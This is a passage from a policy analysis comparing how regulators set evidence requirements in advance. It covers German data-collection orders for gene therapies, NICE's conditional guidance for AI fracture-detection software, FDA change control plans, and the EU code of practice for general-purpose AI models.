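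Der Arzneimittelbrief, a German drug bulletin, reports that the G-BA found no added benefit for Zolgensma in the first benefit assessment because the company submitted no usable data comparing it with nusinersen. The rating reflects only the missing evidence, so Zolgensma may still be the better treatment.

The G-BA's current order, *Onasemnogen-Abeparvovec (spinale Muskelatrophie); Forderung einer anwendungsbegleitenden Datenerhebung und von Auswertungen* (2024), covers children with type 1 or the milder type 2, as well as those who have no symptoms yet. Novartis must report deaths, serious side effects, swallowing and speech, the need for ventilation, and motor milestones such as sitting without support. It must follow the children for 36 months to see which abilities they gain, and for 60 months to see whether they keep them. The G-BA assumed that about 500 patients would be enough, but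 called this only a rough estimate.

The dates below come from the G-BA's decisions, from IQWiG's reviews and from the procedure's public page, G-BA's *Anwendungsbegleitende Datenerhebung und Beschränkung der Versorgungsbefugnis*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2020 | G-BA opens the procedure |
| 1 October 2020 | IQWiG delivers its concept |
| 4 February 2021 | G-BA issues the order |
| 15 August 2021 | Deadline for the first protocol and analysis plan |
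| 1 February 2022 | Data collection begins |
| 20 October 2022 | G-BA demands changes to version 3 of the plans |
| 21 September 2023 | G-BA changes the comparator |
| 6 June 2024 | G-BA demands changes to version 4 |
| 4 December 2025 | G-BA demands changes to version 5 |
| 31 December 2026 | Last day of data for the final analysis |
| 1 July 2027 | Final results due |

Zolgensma received its authorisation in 2020, so doctors had been able to use it for more than a year when collection began.

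The G-BA's order requires Novartis to submit its results by 1 July 2027, and the procedure page gives the same date for the new assessment. *Balancing Rigor and Feasibility of Real-World Data Demands in Germany*, a November 2025 review by Kuchenbecker, Majewska and colleagues, consultants at the firm Putnam, gives April 2028 as the expected date of the first reassessment. That date may be for risdiplam (Evrysdi), another medicine for the same disease, whose reassessment Dörnbrack places in 2028. Even if Novartis meets its deadline, the reassessment will come seven years after the G-BA opened the procedure.

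The study's question also changed after risdiplam, a daily oral medicine, came onto the market in 2021. In September 2023 the G-BA widened the comparator from nusinersen alone to the doctor's choice of nusinersen or risdiplam, and Novartis delivered adapted plans the following February. The amendment kept the question from becoming outdated, but it took about two years, which would be far too slow for AI.

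### Five versions of one plan

Much of the argument over Novartis's plans concerns confounding. Doctors don't choose treatments at random, so the children who receive the gene therapy may be younger or stronger at the start than the others, and would then do better on any medicine. The planned adjustment uses the propensity score, which is the probability that a child would receive the gene therapy given the child's characteristics. In one version of the method, a child who received it despite having only a 20% chance of doing so counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2), because that child resembles the children in the other group.

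The method cannot correct for anything that doctors failed to record. To include more patients, the study also draws on a second registry, RESTORE. IQWiG's *Onasemnogen-Abeparvovec (spinale Muskelatrophie)* (2025), a review of version 5, found that RESTORE lacked more than half of the starting scores on a test of infants' movement. The analysts had to leave that score out of the adjustment, although a child's strength at the start obviously affects how the child does later.

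Some revisions created new problems. In version 4, Novartis deleted a passage on confounding in subgroups. The G-BA objected and Novartis put the passage back, but IQWiG found that it still fell short of the G-BA's demands. In version 5, Novartis replaced the statistical model for events that can happen several times to one child, such as complications. It gave no reason for the change, and IQWiG considered the old model more suitable.

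On 4 December 2025 the G-BA accepted the conduct of the data collection but demanded further changes to the analysis under ten headings. G-BA's *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Feststellung im Verfahren* (2025), the reasons for the decision, require Novartis to return to the old model for repeated events. The company must also show how many children both reached a milestone and kept it, which matters a great deal for a one-time treatment. In one interim result, the confidence interval just included no difference, but the p-value indicated a clear difference. The G-BA called the p-value implausible and told Novartis to discuss any such conflict.

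The G-BA also ruled that Novartis may not use interim results to justify how it merges categories of patients. An analysis plan guards against wishful thinking only if its author writes it before seeing the results, and Novartis submitted version 5 together with its second interim analysis. IQWiG reports that the company recalculated how many patients it needed by using, where possible, outcomes that already showed a statistically significant difference. The order allows Novartis to base this calculation on interim results, but outcomes chosen for their strong early results tend to show smaller differences later, so the study may need more patients than the company calculated.

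Even the threshold for success remained open. Confounding alone could produce a modest difference, so IQWiG wants an effect too large for bias to explain. The whole confidence interval for the relative risk must lie beyond a threshold, which IQWiG has placed between 0.2 and 0.5 when a lower risk is better and between 2 and 5 when a higher one is. IQWiG acknowledges in its methods report that there is no scientific standard for the right value and that the range needs to be reconsidered. In December 2025, nearly five years after the order, the G-BA was still suggesting that Novartis set a specific value as one way to allow for missing data.

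A made-up example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose 250 children receive each treatment, and 60 on the comparator die or need permanent ventilation, compared with 25 on the gene therapy. The relative risk is 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.64. In a randomised trial, that would be strong evidence for the gene therapy. With a threshold of 0.5, however, it fails because the upper end of the interval is above 0.5. The gene therapy would pass only with 18 cases or fewer. A company that learns the threshold after seeing its interim results has a strong incentive to argue for a lenient one.

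The study has four questions for different groups of children, and Novartis expects to recruit too few patients for two of them, at least in the main analysis for one. It still plans to keep recruiting until the last day of data collection. IQWiG agreed that recruitment should continue but wondered whether the last children to join would add much useful data. A child who joined in October 2026 would be followed for less than three months, while the study is meant to follow children for years.

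### Who holds the data

Most of this evidence comes from SMArtCARE, a registry set up by neurologists, paediatric neurologists and a patient organisation. In May 2023 it covered 1,651 patients at 65 centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland (Dörnbrack and Wenzel, *Die Anwendungsbegleitende Datenerhebung*, 2023). Biogen, Novartis and Roche, which sell the three competing medicines, fund the registry but receive no raw data. An academic network, supervised by a steering committee, controls the data and their analysis.

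For the Zolgensma order, the registry also works with independent contractors. Some analyse the data under the agreed plan. Others visit the clinics about four times a year to check the registry's primary outcome entries for every patient in the study against the original medical records. The clinics receive a flat fee for their paperwork whichever medicine a child is taking, which removes one reason to document some children more carefully than others.

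This arrangement makes it much harder for a company to drop patients whose results hurt its case or to try analyses until one looks favourable. Having three competitors among the funders probably helps too, since each would object if the registry favoured another.

But the company still has much influence. Novartis drafts the protocol and the analysis plan, and the unexplained change of statistical model shows that it can alter important details until someone objects. Berenstein points out that the G-BA deals with registries only through the company, so whether the evidence appears at all depends on the company's strategy. One safeguard is that the G-BA publishes the study documents in full, so outsiders can compare the plan with the results, which they cannot do with confidential scientific advice.

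Independently collected data can still be incomplete. Dörnbrack and Wenzel describe families who come to Germany for the infusion and then go home, so nobody records how the child does. A child who changes clinics may appear in the registry twice. The study also needed new consent from patients who had joined the registry earlier, which was a problem when a child had died or the clinic had lost touch with the family.

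AI developers usually hold the records of use themselves, so even an imperfect registry of this kind would be a large change. Hospitals that use an AI system could send records of errors and corrections to a university group. The developers would pay for the work but see only the results. The registry would have to exist before the product did. Even though SMArtCARE was already collecting data when Zolgensma arrived, the G-BA needed 18 months from opening the procedure to starting the collection.

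### Valoctocogene roxaparvovec

A registry that protects data from a company still cannot make the company continue. Valoctocogene roxaparvovec (Roctavian) is BioMarin's gene therapy for severe haemophilia A, an inherited disease in which the body lacks a protein that makes blood clot. The EU granted it conditional authorisation in August 2022. On 2 February 2023 the G-BA ordered data collection and limited prescribing to doctors and clinics that took part.

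Planning then took a year and a half. BioMarin submitted a protocol dated June 2023, the G-BA told it in September what to change, and BioMarin sent a revised draft on time in October (G-BA, 2024). In July 2024 the G-BA accepted the plans on condition of further changes and set 30 August as the start of data collection. BioMarin had until 2 March 2026 to send the corrected plans, a progress report and interim analyses.

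The company sent none of them. G-BA's *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Feststellung im Verfahren* (2026) set out the 2 April 2026 finding that the company had not met its obligations and that the data collection would not go ahead.

A week before the deadline, BioMarin (2026) had announced that it was withdrawing the product from the market because it could not find a buyer. The company said the decision had nothing to do with efficacy or safety. The G-BA did not connect the withdrawal with the missing documents, so only the timing links the two. Still, a company giving up a product has little reason to pay for a study whose main use is to set the product's future price.

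BioMarin's failure to deliver the data had mild consequences for the company. G-BA's *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Änderung der Arzneimittel-Richtlinie* (2026) explains that the G-BA revoked the order, so all remaining deadlines lapsed. The G-BA also lifted the limit on prescribing, whose only purpose had been to produce complete data. However, NBDF, an American foundation for people with bleeding disorders, reported that the product would remain available in Germany only until the end of May.

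The G-BA also notified the national association of health insurers, which can reopen price negotiations when a data collection fails. No new price appears to have followed, and the G-BA imposed no fine. A lower price is a sensible sanction against a company that plans to keep selling, because weak evidence then costs it money every year, but it has almost no force against a company that is leaving the market.

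Insurers may have contributed to the shortage of data. In September 2025 the German haemophilia society complained that very few patients had received the new haemophilia gene therapies outside clinical trials, and that insurers had delayed paying for some of them without good reason (DHG, 2025). The society wants better access for its members, so its account of the delays is partisan. But a study of ordinary care needs patients who are treated outside trials, and every refused or postponed treatment leaves it with less data to analyse.

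BioMarin has promised to keep monitoring the people it has treated, and the World Federation of Hemophilia (WFH) has urged it to preserve the clinical data. These data may reveal late side effects, but they won't provide the comparison that the G-BA ordered.

Product withdrawal is a greater risk to evidence collection for AI than for drugs, because developers retire models far more often than drug companies retire medicines. A duty to collect data that ended when the model was withdrawn would often lapse before the results were due. It would be safer to hold the developer to the duty even after it retires the model, and to have it pay for the study in advance so that an outside body could finish it.

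### The record across all procedures

Berenstein's figures from May 2025 and those of Kuchenbecker and colleagues from that November show how rarely a procedure gets as far as Zolgensma's.

| Status | Berenstein | Kuchenbecker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinued | 6 | 6 |
| Collection running | 5 | 5 |
| Ordered but not carried out, or not started | 2 | 3 |
| Still open, or initiated | 2 | 7 |
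| Total | 15 | 21 |

Kuchenbecker and colleagues report that the G-BA had considered 21 indications (uses of a medicine for a particular disease). Their four categories add up to 21, so each indication seems to be counted only once, and the seven "initiated" procedures are probably those that had not reached any of the other stages. Berenstein counts nine orders, of which five were running, two had failed and two were open. The six discontinued procedures apparently ended before the G-BA issued an order. The two totals differ mainly in how many early procedures they include.

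Both counts date from before the valoctocogene collection ended. It was presumably one of the five then running, so if nothing else has changed, four are still running.

The G-BA is right to discontinue a procedure if it finds, before anyone has spent years on it, that Germany has too few patients to answer the question. The collections that began and then produced nothing are more troubling, as are the orders that companies never carried out.

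Kuchenbecker and colleagues argue, as industry usually does, that the demands are often not feasible. They cite slow agreement on protocols, unsuitable registries and the difficulty of controlling for confounding. In their view, the greatest obstacle was either a shortage of patients in Germany or the manufacturer's decision not to submit a protocol. The second is the company's choice, so it is hardly proof that the study was impossible. They also consider it inefficient to adapt existing registries and recommend a European one, which would include more patients and spread the cost.

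IQWiG's methods report, finished in October 2025, addresses most of the same complaints. It accepts that patient numbers are inevitably small in rare diseases and that early sample size estimates are only a guide. But it considers existing registries the most suitable source, and says studies based on them can close the evidence gap if the data are good enough. Most of its remedies involve more work at the start. It recommends that researchers search the literature and ask clinicians which confounders matter, merge those that overlap, and record only what the analysis needs. It also suggests that companies wanting to use a registry could help pay for its permanent upkeep.

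IQWiG is less reassuring about small patient numbers. It found simulation studies in which propensity scores gave usable results with few patients, but these studies only partly resembled the German collections, and it concluded that it remains unclear when the method will work. Companies are already running these collections because they are legally required to, so IQWiG's conclusion supports the industry's complaint more strongly than the consultants' figures do.

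A fixed question does not guarantee an answer, even when the authority asking it has the force of law. For Zolgensma, the G-BA had a precise question, a running registry and a manufacturer that met its deadlines, but two of the four parts may still fail for lack of patients. With valoctocogene, the manufacturer stopped. Anyone drafting an evidence objective should settle beforehand how many cases the answer needs, where they will come from, and what the decision-maker will do if no answer arrives.

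Berenstein would let the G-BA order randomised studies within registries. Patients would be assigned to treatments at random, and doctors would record the results as part of ordinary care. This would remove most of the confounding, so the threshold would not need to be so demanding, though parents might well refuse to let their child be randomly assigned to a single infusion or years of injections. AI would often be easier to study this way. A bank that introduces a new model can give it to a randomly chosen half of its branches in January and the other half in July, and compare the two groups' error rates in between.

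## NICE and the assessment of AI used in health care

For some AI products, NICE already lists the questions that later evidence must answer and lets hospitals use the product in the meantime. In January 2025 it did this for four programs that each do one narrow job, looking for broken bones on X-rays. Unlike the G-BA, NICE cannot order a company to collect data, but it can withdraw its guidance if the company doesn't. NICE has also commissioned a study of how well its methods would work for AI systems that do many jobs and keep changing after hospitals adopt them.

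### Early value assessment

NICE uses early value assessment for promising devices, tests and software that do not yet have enough evidence for a full assessment. It now calls the result early-use guidance. Under *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a chapter of NICE's current manual, a committee considers whether the product could plausibly meet an unmet need and be worth its price, and whether the National Health Service (NHS) could manage the risks of using it early. The committee can let the NHS use the product while more evidence comes in, ask for more research first, or advise against it.

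Companies have good reason to want early use, because the NHS then pays for the product out of its core budget. If the committee asks for more research, the money has to come from the company, research grants or other NHS funds. The committee has to be more confident of a product's value when early use involves large costs that the NHS could not recover, such as building a new operating theatre, than when the NHS could easily stop using the product, as with software priced per scan.

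When it allows early use, the committee lists the uncertainties that matter most to the later decision. The evidence must be able to resolve them within three years of publication, except in unusual cases. The G-BA's order for Zolgensma, which follows children for up to 60 months, would have needed an exception. The limit keeps the questions answerable but tends to exclude slow effects, such as whether doctors who rely on software for ten years get worse at reading X-rays.

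### Software that detects fractures

In urgent care, the clinician treating the patient usually reads the X-ray first. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer writes the definitive report, sometimes days or weeks later. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) cites research estimating that fractures are missed or diagnosed late in around 3% to 10% of cases. The AI programs analyse the image and mark suspected fractures, and the clinician decides what to do.

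NICE found 16 relevant studies, most of them about two of the five products under review. In one study, emergency doctors detected 61% of fractures without a program called BoneView and 74% with it. The studies typically found no increase in false alarms. For a product called qMSK, NICE found no study that compared clinicians with and without the software, so it restricted qMSK to research. This is another case of the comparator problem, which a conversation before the studies began might have prevented.

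Suppose 1,000 patients have X-rays and 300 of them have a fracture. At the rates in the BoneView study, doctors would miss 117 fractures without the program and 78 with it. NICE's exploratory model put the cost at £1 per scan, so finding the 39 extra fractures would cost £1,000, or about £26 each. The radiologist's report should catch many of the missed fractures anyway, so the NHS would mostly be paying for earlier detection. The value of earlier detection depends on what happens to patients before the report arrives. NICE had limited evidence on this for three of the four programs it allowed and none for the fourth.

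NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* (2025) therefore sets the same questions for all four companies:

| Evidence gap | Importance | Main data NICE wants |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy in urgent care | Essential | Diagnoses with and without the software, checked against experts |
| Clinical and service outcomes | Essential | Recalls to hospital, harm from missed fractures, unnecessary referrals |
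| Effectiveness in different groups | Supporting | Results by age, sex, ethnicity, income, fracture type and bone disease |
| Costs | Supporting | Installation, training, updates and technical support |

The committee will not recommend routine use unless the companies fill both essential evidence gaps. None of the four products had any evidence on the supporting gaps.

NICE suggests assessing the software's accuracy with a concordance study, which measures how far different methods agree. Emergency centres would supply anonymised images, and clinicians would read them with and without the software. Ideally, an expert panel working without AI would provide the correct diagnosis. NICE also wants results for the software alone, even though no hospital would use it that way, to separate its performance from the clinician's.

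That separation becomes useful if clinicians come to disagree with the software less often, say in 8% of cases in the first month and 2% a year later. Either the software has improved or the clinicians have stopped checking it, a habit known as automation bias. Running the software alone on the original images would help to show which.

NICE proposes comparing patient outcomes before and after a hospital installs the software, ideally alongside outcomes over the same periods at a hospital that has not installed it. If recalls fall from 5% to 3% of patients in the first hospital and from 5% to 4% in the second, researchers can attribute only about one percentage point of the first hospital's fall to the software. National NHS datasets on imaging, emergency care and hospital stays already hold some of the outcomes, but researchers would have to link them to each other and to the new data. NICE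 prefers randomised trials where they can answer the question, and unlike the G-BA it is free to ask for them.

The companies are responsible for collecting and analysing the data. They had six months to confirm that agreements were in place, must report every year, and must submit their evidence after two years. They must also report which version they tested and how they will monitor the effect of later updates. If a product changes in a way that affects the study, they must tell NICE as soon as possible. NICE states in the plan that it "will" withdraw the guidance if a company does not meet the monitoring conditions, but states in the guidance that it "may" do so. NICE names research funding and a shortage of staff among the possible barriers.

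One commenter on the draft guidance wanted evaluation without industry sponsorship, because sponsored studies had shown better results. NICE replied by restating the comparator and the need for more research on accuracy. An expert panel and a published list of outcomes make it harder for a company to make its product look better than it is, but they are weaker protection than the German registry, where an academic network holds the data.

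NICE's plan fixes the question, comparison, outcomes and date, but it also leaves out how large an improvement would be enough. A company whose software raises detection by three percentage points could not tell from the plan whether it had succeeded. There is a case for this flexibility, since the committee has to weigh accuracy, outcomes and cost together, and a small gain may be worthwhile at £1 per scan. But without a threshold, everyone can argue about the standard after seeing the results, as Novartis and the G-BA were still able to do.

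The two years run until January 2027, so NICE has yet to decide on routine use. NICE (2025) has renumbered the guidance without changing its recommendations. NICE took the same approach in October 2025 with *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid opportunistic detection of vertebral fragility fractures* (2025), which covers software that looks for fractures in weakened spines and has its own evidence plan. By contrast, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

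### Another meaning of frontier AI

The NICE Decision Support Unit is a group of university researchers who advise NICE on methods. Its *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies* makes clear that NICE commissioned the study with the usual meaning of frontier AI in mind. In the report that followed in February 2026, Hill and colleagues adopted a different definition. They call a technology frontier AI, regardless of its size or novelty, if its effects depend on how people configure, integrate and oversee it, and if it can change in important ways after deployment.

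Their main example is a "copilot" built into a hospital's electronic patient records. It might summarise a patient's history, draft notes or prepare follow-up actions, and what it does depends on which records it can read and whether a clinician must approve its output. They contrast this with a locally installed program that flags chest X-rays for a suspected collapsed lung, gives a yes-or-no answer and rarely changes. The fracture programs seem closer to the second product, even though they are recent and use AI.

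This definition suits NICE, which has to judge products used in hospitals. It also means the recommendations assume identifiable users and a particular place in patient care. The research behind them is still limited. Hill and colleagues reviewed 37 documents, of which 17 were guidance, policy or frameworks, and found few studies of real outcomes from interventions described as frontier AI. Their report is advice that NICE may use or ignore.

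### Changing products and ageing evidence

Unannounced changes to an AI system are a particular problem for NICE because it may no longer be able to say exactly what it recommended. Hill and colleagues point out that a supplier can change the model or the documents the system consults, and that hospitals can also make changes, for example to how they use the system in their work. Each change can affect patients or costs.

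Evidence about AI therefore goes out of date faster than evidence about medicines. A medicine usually stays the same and only the alternatives to it change, as they did when risdiplam arrived during the Zolgensma study.

Suppose a hospital collects data evenly for two years on a system that its supplier updates every month. At the end, only about 4% of the data comes from the version then in use. The analysts can pool the data from all 24 versions only if they assume that the updates made little difference to the results. Someone therefore has to test each update as it arrives, or the study will produce a precise average across 24 versions instead of a result for the version that hospitals can buy.

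Dolin and colleagues describe how even software that never changes can become less accurate, because changes in patients, equipment or medical practice can make the patterns it has learned less reliable. For example, a hospital might buy a new X-ray machine whose images differ slightly from those the program learned from. Average accuracy can also stay high while performance worsens for one group of patients. Detecting these problems requires correct diagnoses to compare with the program's answers, and these are often late, expensive or missing. Dolin and colleagues discuss only programs that make predictions. Checking is probably harder for systems that write text, because two good summaries of the same patient can differ.

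A fixed review date is a poor solution. Hill and colleagues note that NICE often used to promise a review after a set period but relatively rarely carried one out. It may also take months of analysis to find out whether a registry contains important new evidence. Reviewing every change has drawbacks too. Strict rules tempt companies to make updates quietly or describe them as something else, while loose rules let important changes through unreviewed.

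### What NICE could settle in advance

Five of the twelve recommendations that Hill and colleagues make bear directly on questions agreed beforehand. They also judged how easily NICE could adopt each one:

| Recommendation | What it would settle | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the comparator | Which existing practice NICE compares the system with, and why | High |
| Tie guidance to a version, configuration and use | Which system the guidance covers, and which changes lead to a review | Moderate |
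| Make use conditional | What evidence is due, and when use must stop | Moderate |
| Specify the system exactly | Which model, instructions, data, safeguards and users are involved | Lower |
| Require a change plan | Which updates the company expects, and how it will test and report them | Lower |

An exact specification would identify the model, the software that coordinates its work, the documents it retrieves, its standard instructions and its safety filters. It would also state who uses the system, who checks its output, how it connects to other systems and which tasks lie outside the recommendation. These details matter because two hospitals could use the same documentation assistant in different ways. One could have it draft notes that a clinician must edit and sign, while the other lets it fill in the patient record automatically and suggest follow-up actions. A study of the first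 arrangement would provide little evidence about the safety of the second.

NICE could then tie its guidance to the arrangement that the company had tested. Hill and colleagues imagine a triage system that marks high-risk patients for a clinician to review, and later begins to prioritise appointments itself. The model may be identical, but the system has more autonomy, so NICE should look again. They propose a short list of changes that would always prompt a review, such as a new group of patients or a larger role in care, along with warning signs from actual use. Manufacturers may not know that a hospital has begun to use their product differently, so Hill and colleagues suggest that contracts should assign the duty to report such changes.

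The comparator needs justification partly because usual care may already include AI by the time NICE is asked for guidance. Some clinicians use general-purpose chatbots without their employer's approval, so a hospital deciding whether to buy an official assistant may be choosing between supervised and unsupervised use. If so, a study comparing the assistant with clinicians who use no AI would not measure the difference that buying it would make.

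Conditional use would work much as it does for the fracture programs, but with explicit rules for stopping. NICE might end or restrict use if a regulator withdrew its approval or issued a safety warning, if the agreed monitoring did not happen, or if hospitals broke the conditions. Contracts would have to make it practical to switch the system off. A hospital that has reorganised its staff around an AI system may find it difficult to stop using it, even if the contract allows it.

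Hill and colleagues consider it moderately feasible to tie guidance to a configuration, but this depends on a specification of the configuration, which they place in the hardest group. They explain that suppliers do not yet provide the necessary information consistently, and that change plans would require new ways of tracking updates between reviews. Without a description of the system, NICE can hardly detect departures from it. NICE could start with a rough specification and improve it, but until then its guidance would be tied to little more than a product name and a stated use.

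### How the FDA agrees to changes beforehand

For change plans, Hill and colleagues look to the FDA's predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan when it applies to sell an AI-enabled device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the plan's three parts: a description of the specific changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an impact assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025.

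In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Nurses learn to ignore it if it gives too many false alarms, so the manufacturer plans to retrain the model to produce fewer. The plan requires the retrained model to give significantly fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within an agreed margin of the original. The manufacturer retrains the model according to the protocol and meets both targets, so it can release the update after changing the label and informing users.

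The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. The update must then reliably detect more than 88%. In a test on 2,500 emergencies, it detects 2,240, or 89.6%. If the original 90% is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.4% to 90.8%, and the update passes. With the same 89.6% in a test on only 500 emergencies, the interval would run from 86.9% to 92.3%, and the update would fail because the test could not rule out a loss of two percentage points or more.

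Each update is compared with the original device rather than the previous version. Otherwise, five updates could each lower detection by 1.5 percentage points and pass, even though together they would lower it from 90% to 82.5%.

In another version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, and its sensitivity and false alarm rate are no worse than before. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the existing plan contains no method for testing predictions. A planned change can also fall outside the agreement if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In an FDA example, a manufacturer of ventilator software needed a new submission because it had to use a different reference standard from the one it had promised.

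NICE's version would be less powerful than the FDA's. Hill and colleagues want NICE to use change plans only to decide when its guidance needs review, not to approve them. The FDA's plans benefit a company by letting it skip a new application. A plan for NICE would mainly add to the company's reporting, unless NICE promised to leave its guidance unchanged as long as updates stayed within the plan.

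### From hospital tools to general-purpose models

Much of this would work for any AI system, whatever people use it for. A frontier developer could record the exact version and settings behind each result, keep a set of test cases for later versions, and compare each update with the original release. It could also agree on when evidence is due and what happens if it does not arrive. Developers may have to replace test cases that become too easy for new models.

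The question itself is much harder to transfer to general-purpose models. The fracture programs have a known user, a known task and an obvious comparator. A general-purpose model may do thousands of tasks for anyone who uses it, so no single population or comparator fits. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, accept in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that methods built for a single task do not suit such models. They recommend choosing a limited number of "critical user journeys", each with a particular user, goal and series of steps, such as a member of the public checking symptoms or a clinician summarising notes.

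Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also divide evaluation into three stages. Developers test the model's basic abilities and safety, then test each product in its intended setting. After deployment, the developer monitors changes in performance, while the organisation using a professional tool checks whether it is safe in daily work. This division is sensible, but it makes organisations that may have little money or expertise responsible for collecting part of the evidence. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also warn that holding data in separate organisations may limit monitoring.

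An agreement about a general-purpose model could follow the same division. Some questions would apply to the model whatever its use, such as whether it helps people make weapons. A few others would address important uses, each with its own comparator. For symptom checking, one question might be how often the model fails to send someone with signs of a heart attack to hospital, compared with a telephone advice line. The agreement would not cover most uses of the model, but it would make clear which ones had evidence behind them.

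Change plans would also be harder to apply to general-purpose models. The FDA can tell an allowed update from a disallowed one because the manufacturer has stated what the device is for and who may use it. In another of the FDA's examples, a company needs a new submission to offer patients a skin-lesion program authorised for clinicians. A general-purpose model is already open to patients, clinicians and everyone else. When an update adds an ability, people can use it whether or not the developer advertises it. A rule based on the developer's claims would therefore miss many important changes. The triggers would have to be based on the abilities found in testing and on how people are observed to use the model.

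Hospital tools also increasingly depend on general-purpose models that the toolmakers do not control. Suppose 40 companies build products on one model, and each promises NICE to test every update before it affects patients. They can keep that promise only if the model's developer tells them when it will change the model and leaves the old version running while they test. A single agreement with the developer, covering both conditions, would allow all 40 companies to keep their promise.

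## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

EU law already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to plan some of their evidence. Article 55 of the AI Act covers systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm, for example from help with biological weapons. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, and it explains how developers can comply with the article. A developer that signs the code has to decide before release which dangers to test for, what result would be unacceptable and how to monitor the model afterwards. This is the closest existing duty to planning evidence around a release, although the developer makes most of the decisions itself.

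Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet their duties under the Act either way. The European Commission's official page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that signatories can show compliance by following it, which reduces their paperwork. Other developers have to show compliance in some other way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter, add in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

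### What the developer decides before release

A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. It then has four weeks to finalise a framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and it must finish at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. A framework covers a company's models in general, so its questions can carry over from one model to the next. This avoids part of the delay of consulting separately on every model.

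The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. The code therefore sets the main subjects, and the developer writes the scenarios that make them testable, such as a criminal group using the model to break into a power company's network.

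The developer also sets the thresholds, for which the code gives no values. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. It must add a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's capabilities. It may release the model only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable.

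Suppose two developers test equally capable models on the same 40 hacking tasks, and each model completes 17 of them, or 42.5%. The first developer set a tier at 50% with a margin of ten percentage points, so it treats the tier as reached at 40% and must add safeguards before release. The second set its tier at 60% with a margin of five points, so it can release its model as it is. Both have followed the code, provided they can justify their tiers and margins.

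The two companies would probably not even use the same tasks, because each developer picks its own tasks and scoring. The code's rules about quality are still demanding. Signatories must run evaluations that are at least state of the art, try to bring out everything the model can do, and match the skill of likely attackers. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for this work for most risks.

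The code also leaves the comparator open. It describes cyber risk partly in terms of a model "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, but the comparison could be with an attacker who has no AI, with the developer's previous model or with a competitor's model already on sale. A developer that always compares its models with its competitors' latest ones may find that each release changes little, even if attacks become much easier over three years.

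### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model as well. These evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the developer and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They should have enough time to design or adapt tests, so they can write some of the questions. The developer chooses the evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office.

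A developer can go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because qualified testers for biological weapons risks are so scarce, this exception could matter a good deal.

A developer also does not need an outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, though the developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. This sensibly spares a company from commissioning a full outside test of a smaller, weaker model. But an exempted model can apparently serve as the reference for the next one once it has passed the rest of the assessment, so five models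 in a row could each gain a little without any outside evaluation. The FDA prevents this drift by comparing every update with the original device.

Outside evaluators have so far had less access to models than the code would allow. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, find that evaluators have typically tested models through an external interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems. The code provides for deeper access where appropriate, including to a model's internal activations and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued for such access while the code was still in draft.

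### The model report

By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office a model report. It contains the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, any available reports by outside evaluators, and a detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The contents must include the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's argument would no longer hold. If the developer made these conditions specific enough, they could work as trigger thresholds, which are values agreed in advance that start a reassessment once crossed. The developer must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and which new safeguards it plans. This outline is a rudimentary change plan, but it lacks the agreed test for each change that the FDA requires.

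The code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before release. The office may not receive the report until release day, or up to 15 business days later if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has received a shorter interim version. Unlike a request for early scientific advice, the report reaches the office after testing is finished.

### Monitoring and updates

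After release, signatories must gather information that could show that a risk has become unacceptable. The code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, watching public forums for signs of misuse, and analysing records of use in ways that protect privacy. It does not specify what signatories must find out, or by when. A developer could use all of these methods and still be unable to tell whether criminals used the new model to break into more small businesses in its first year than they did with the previous one.

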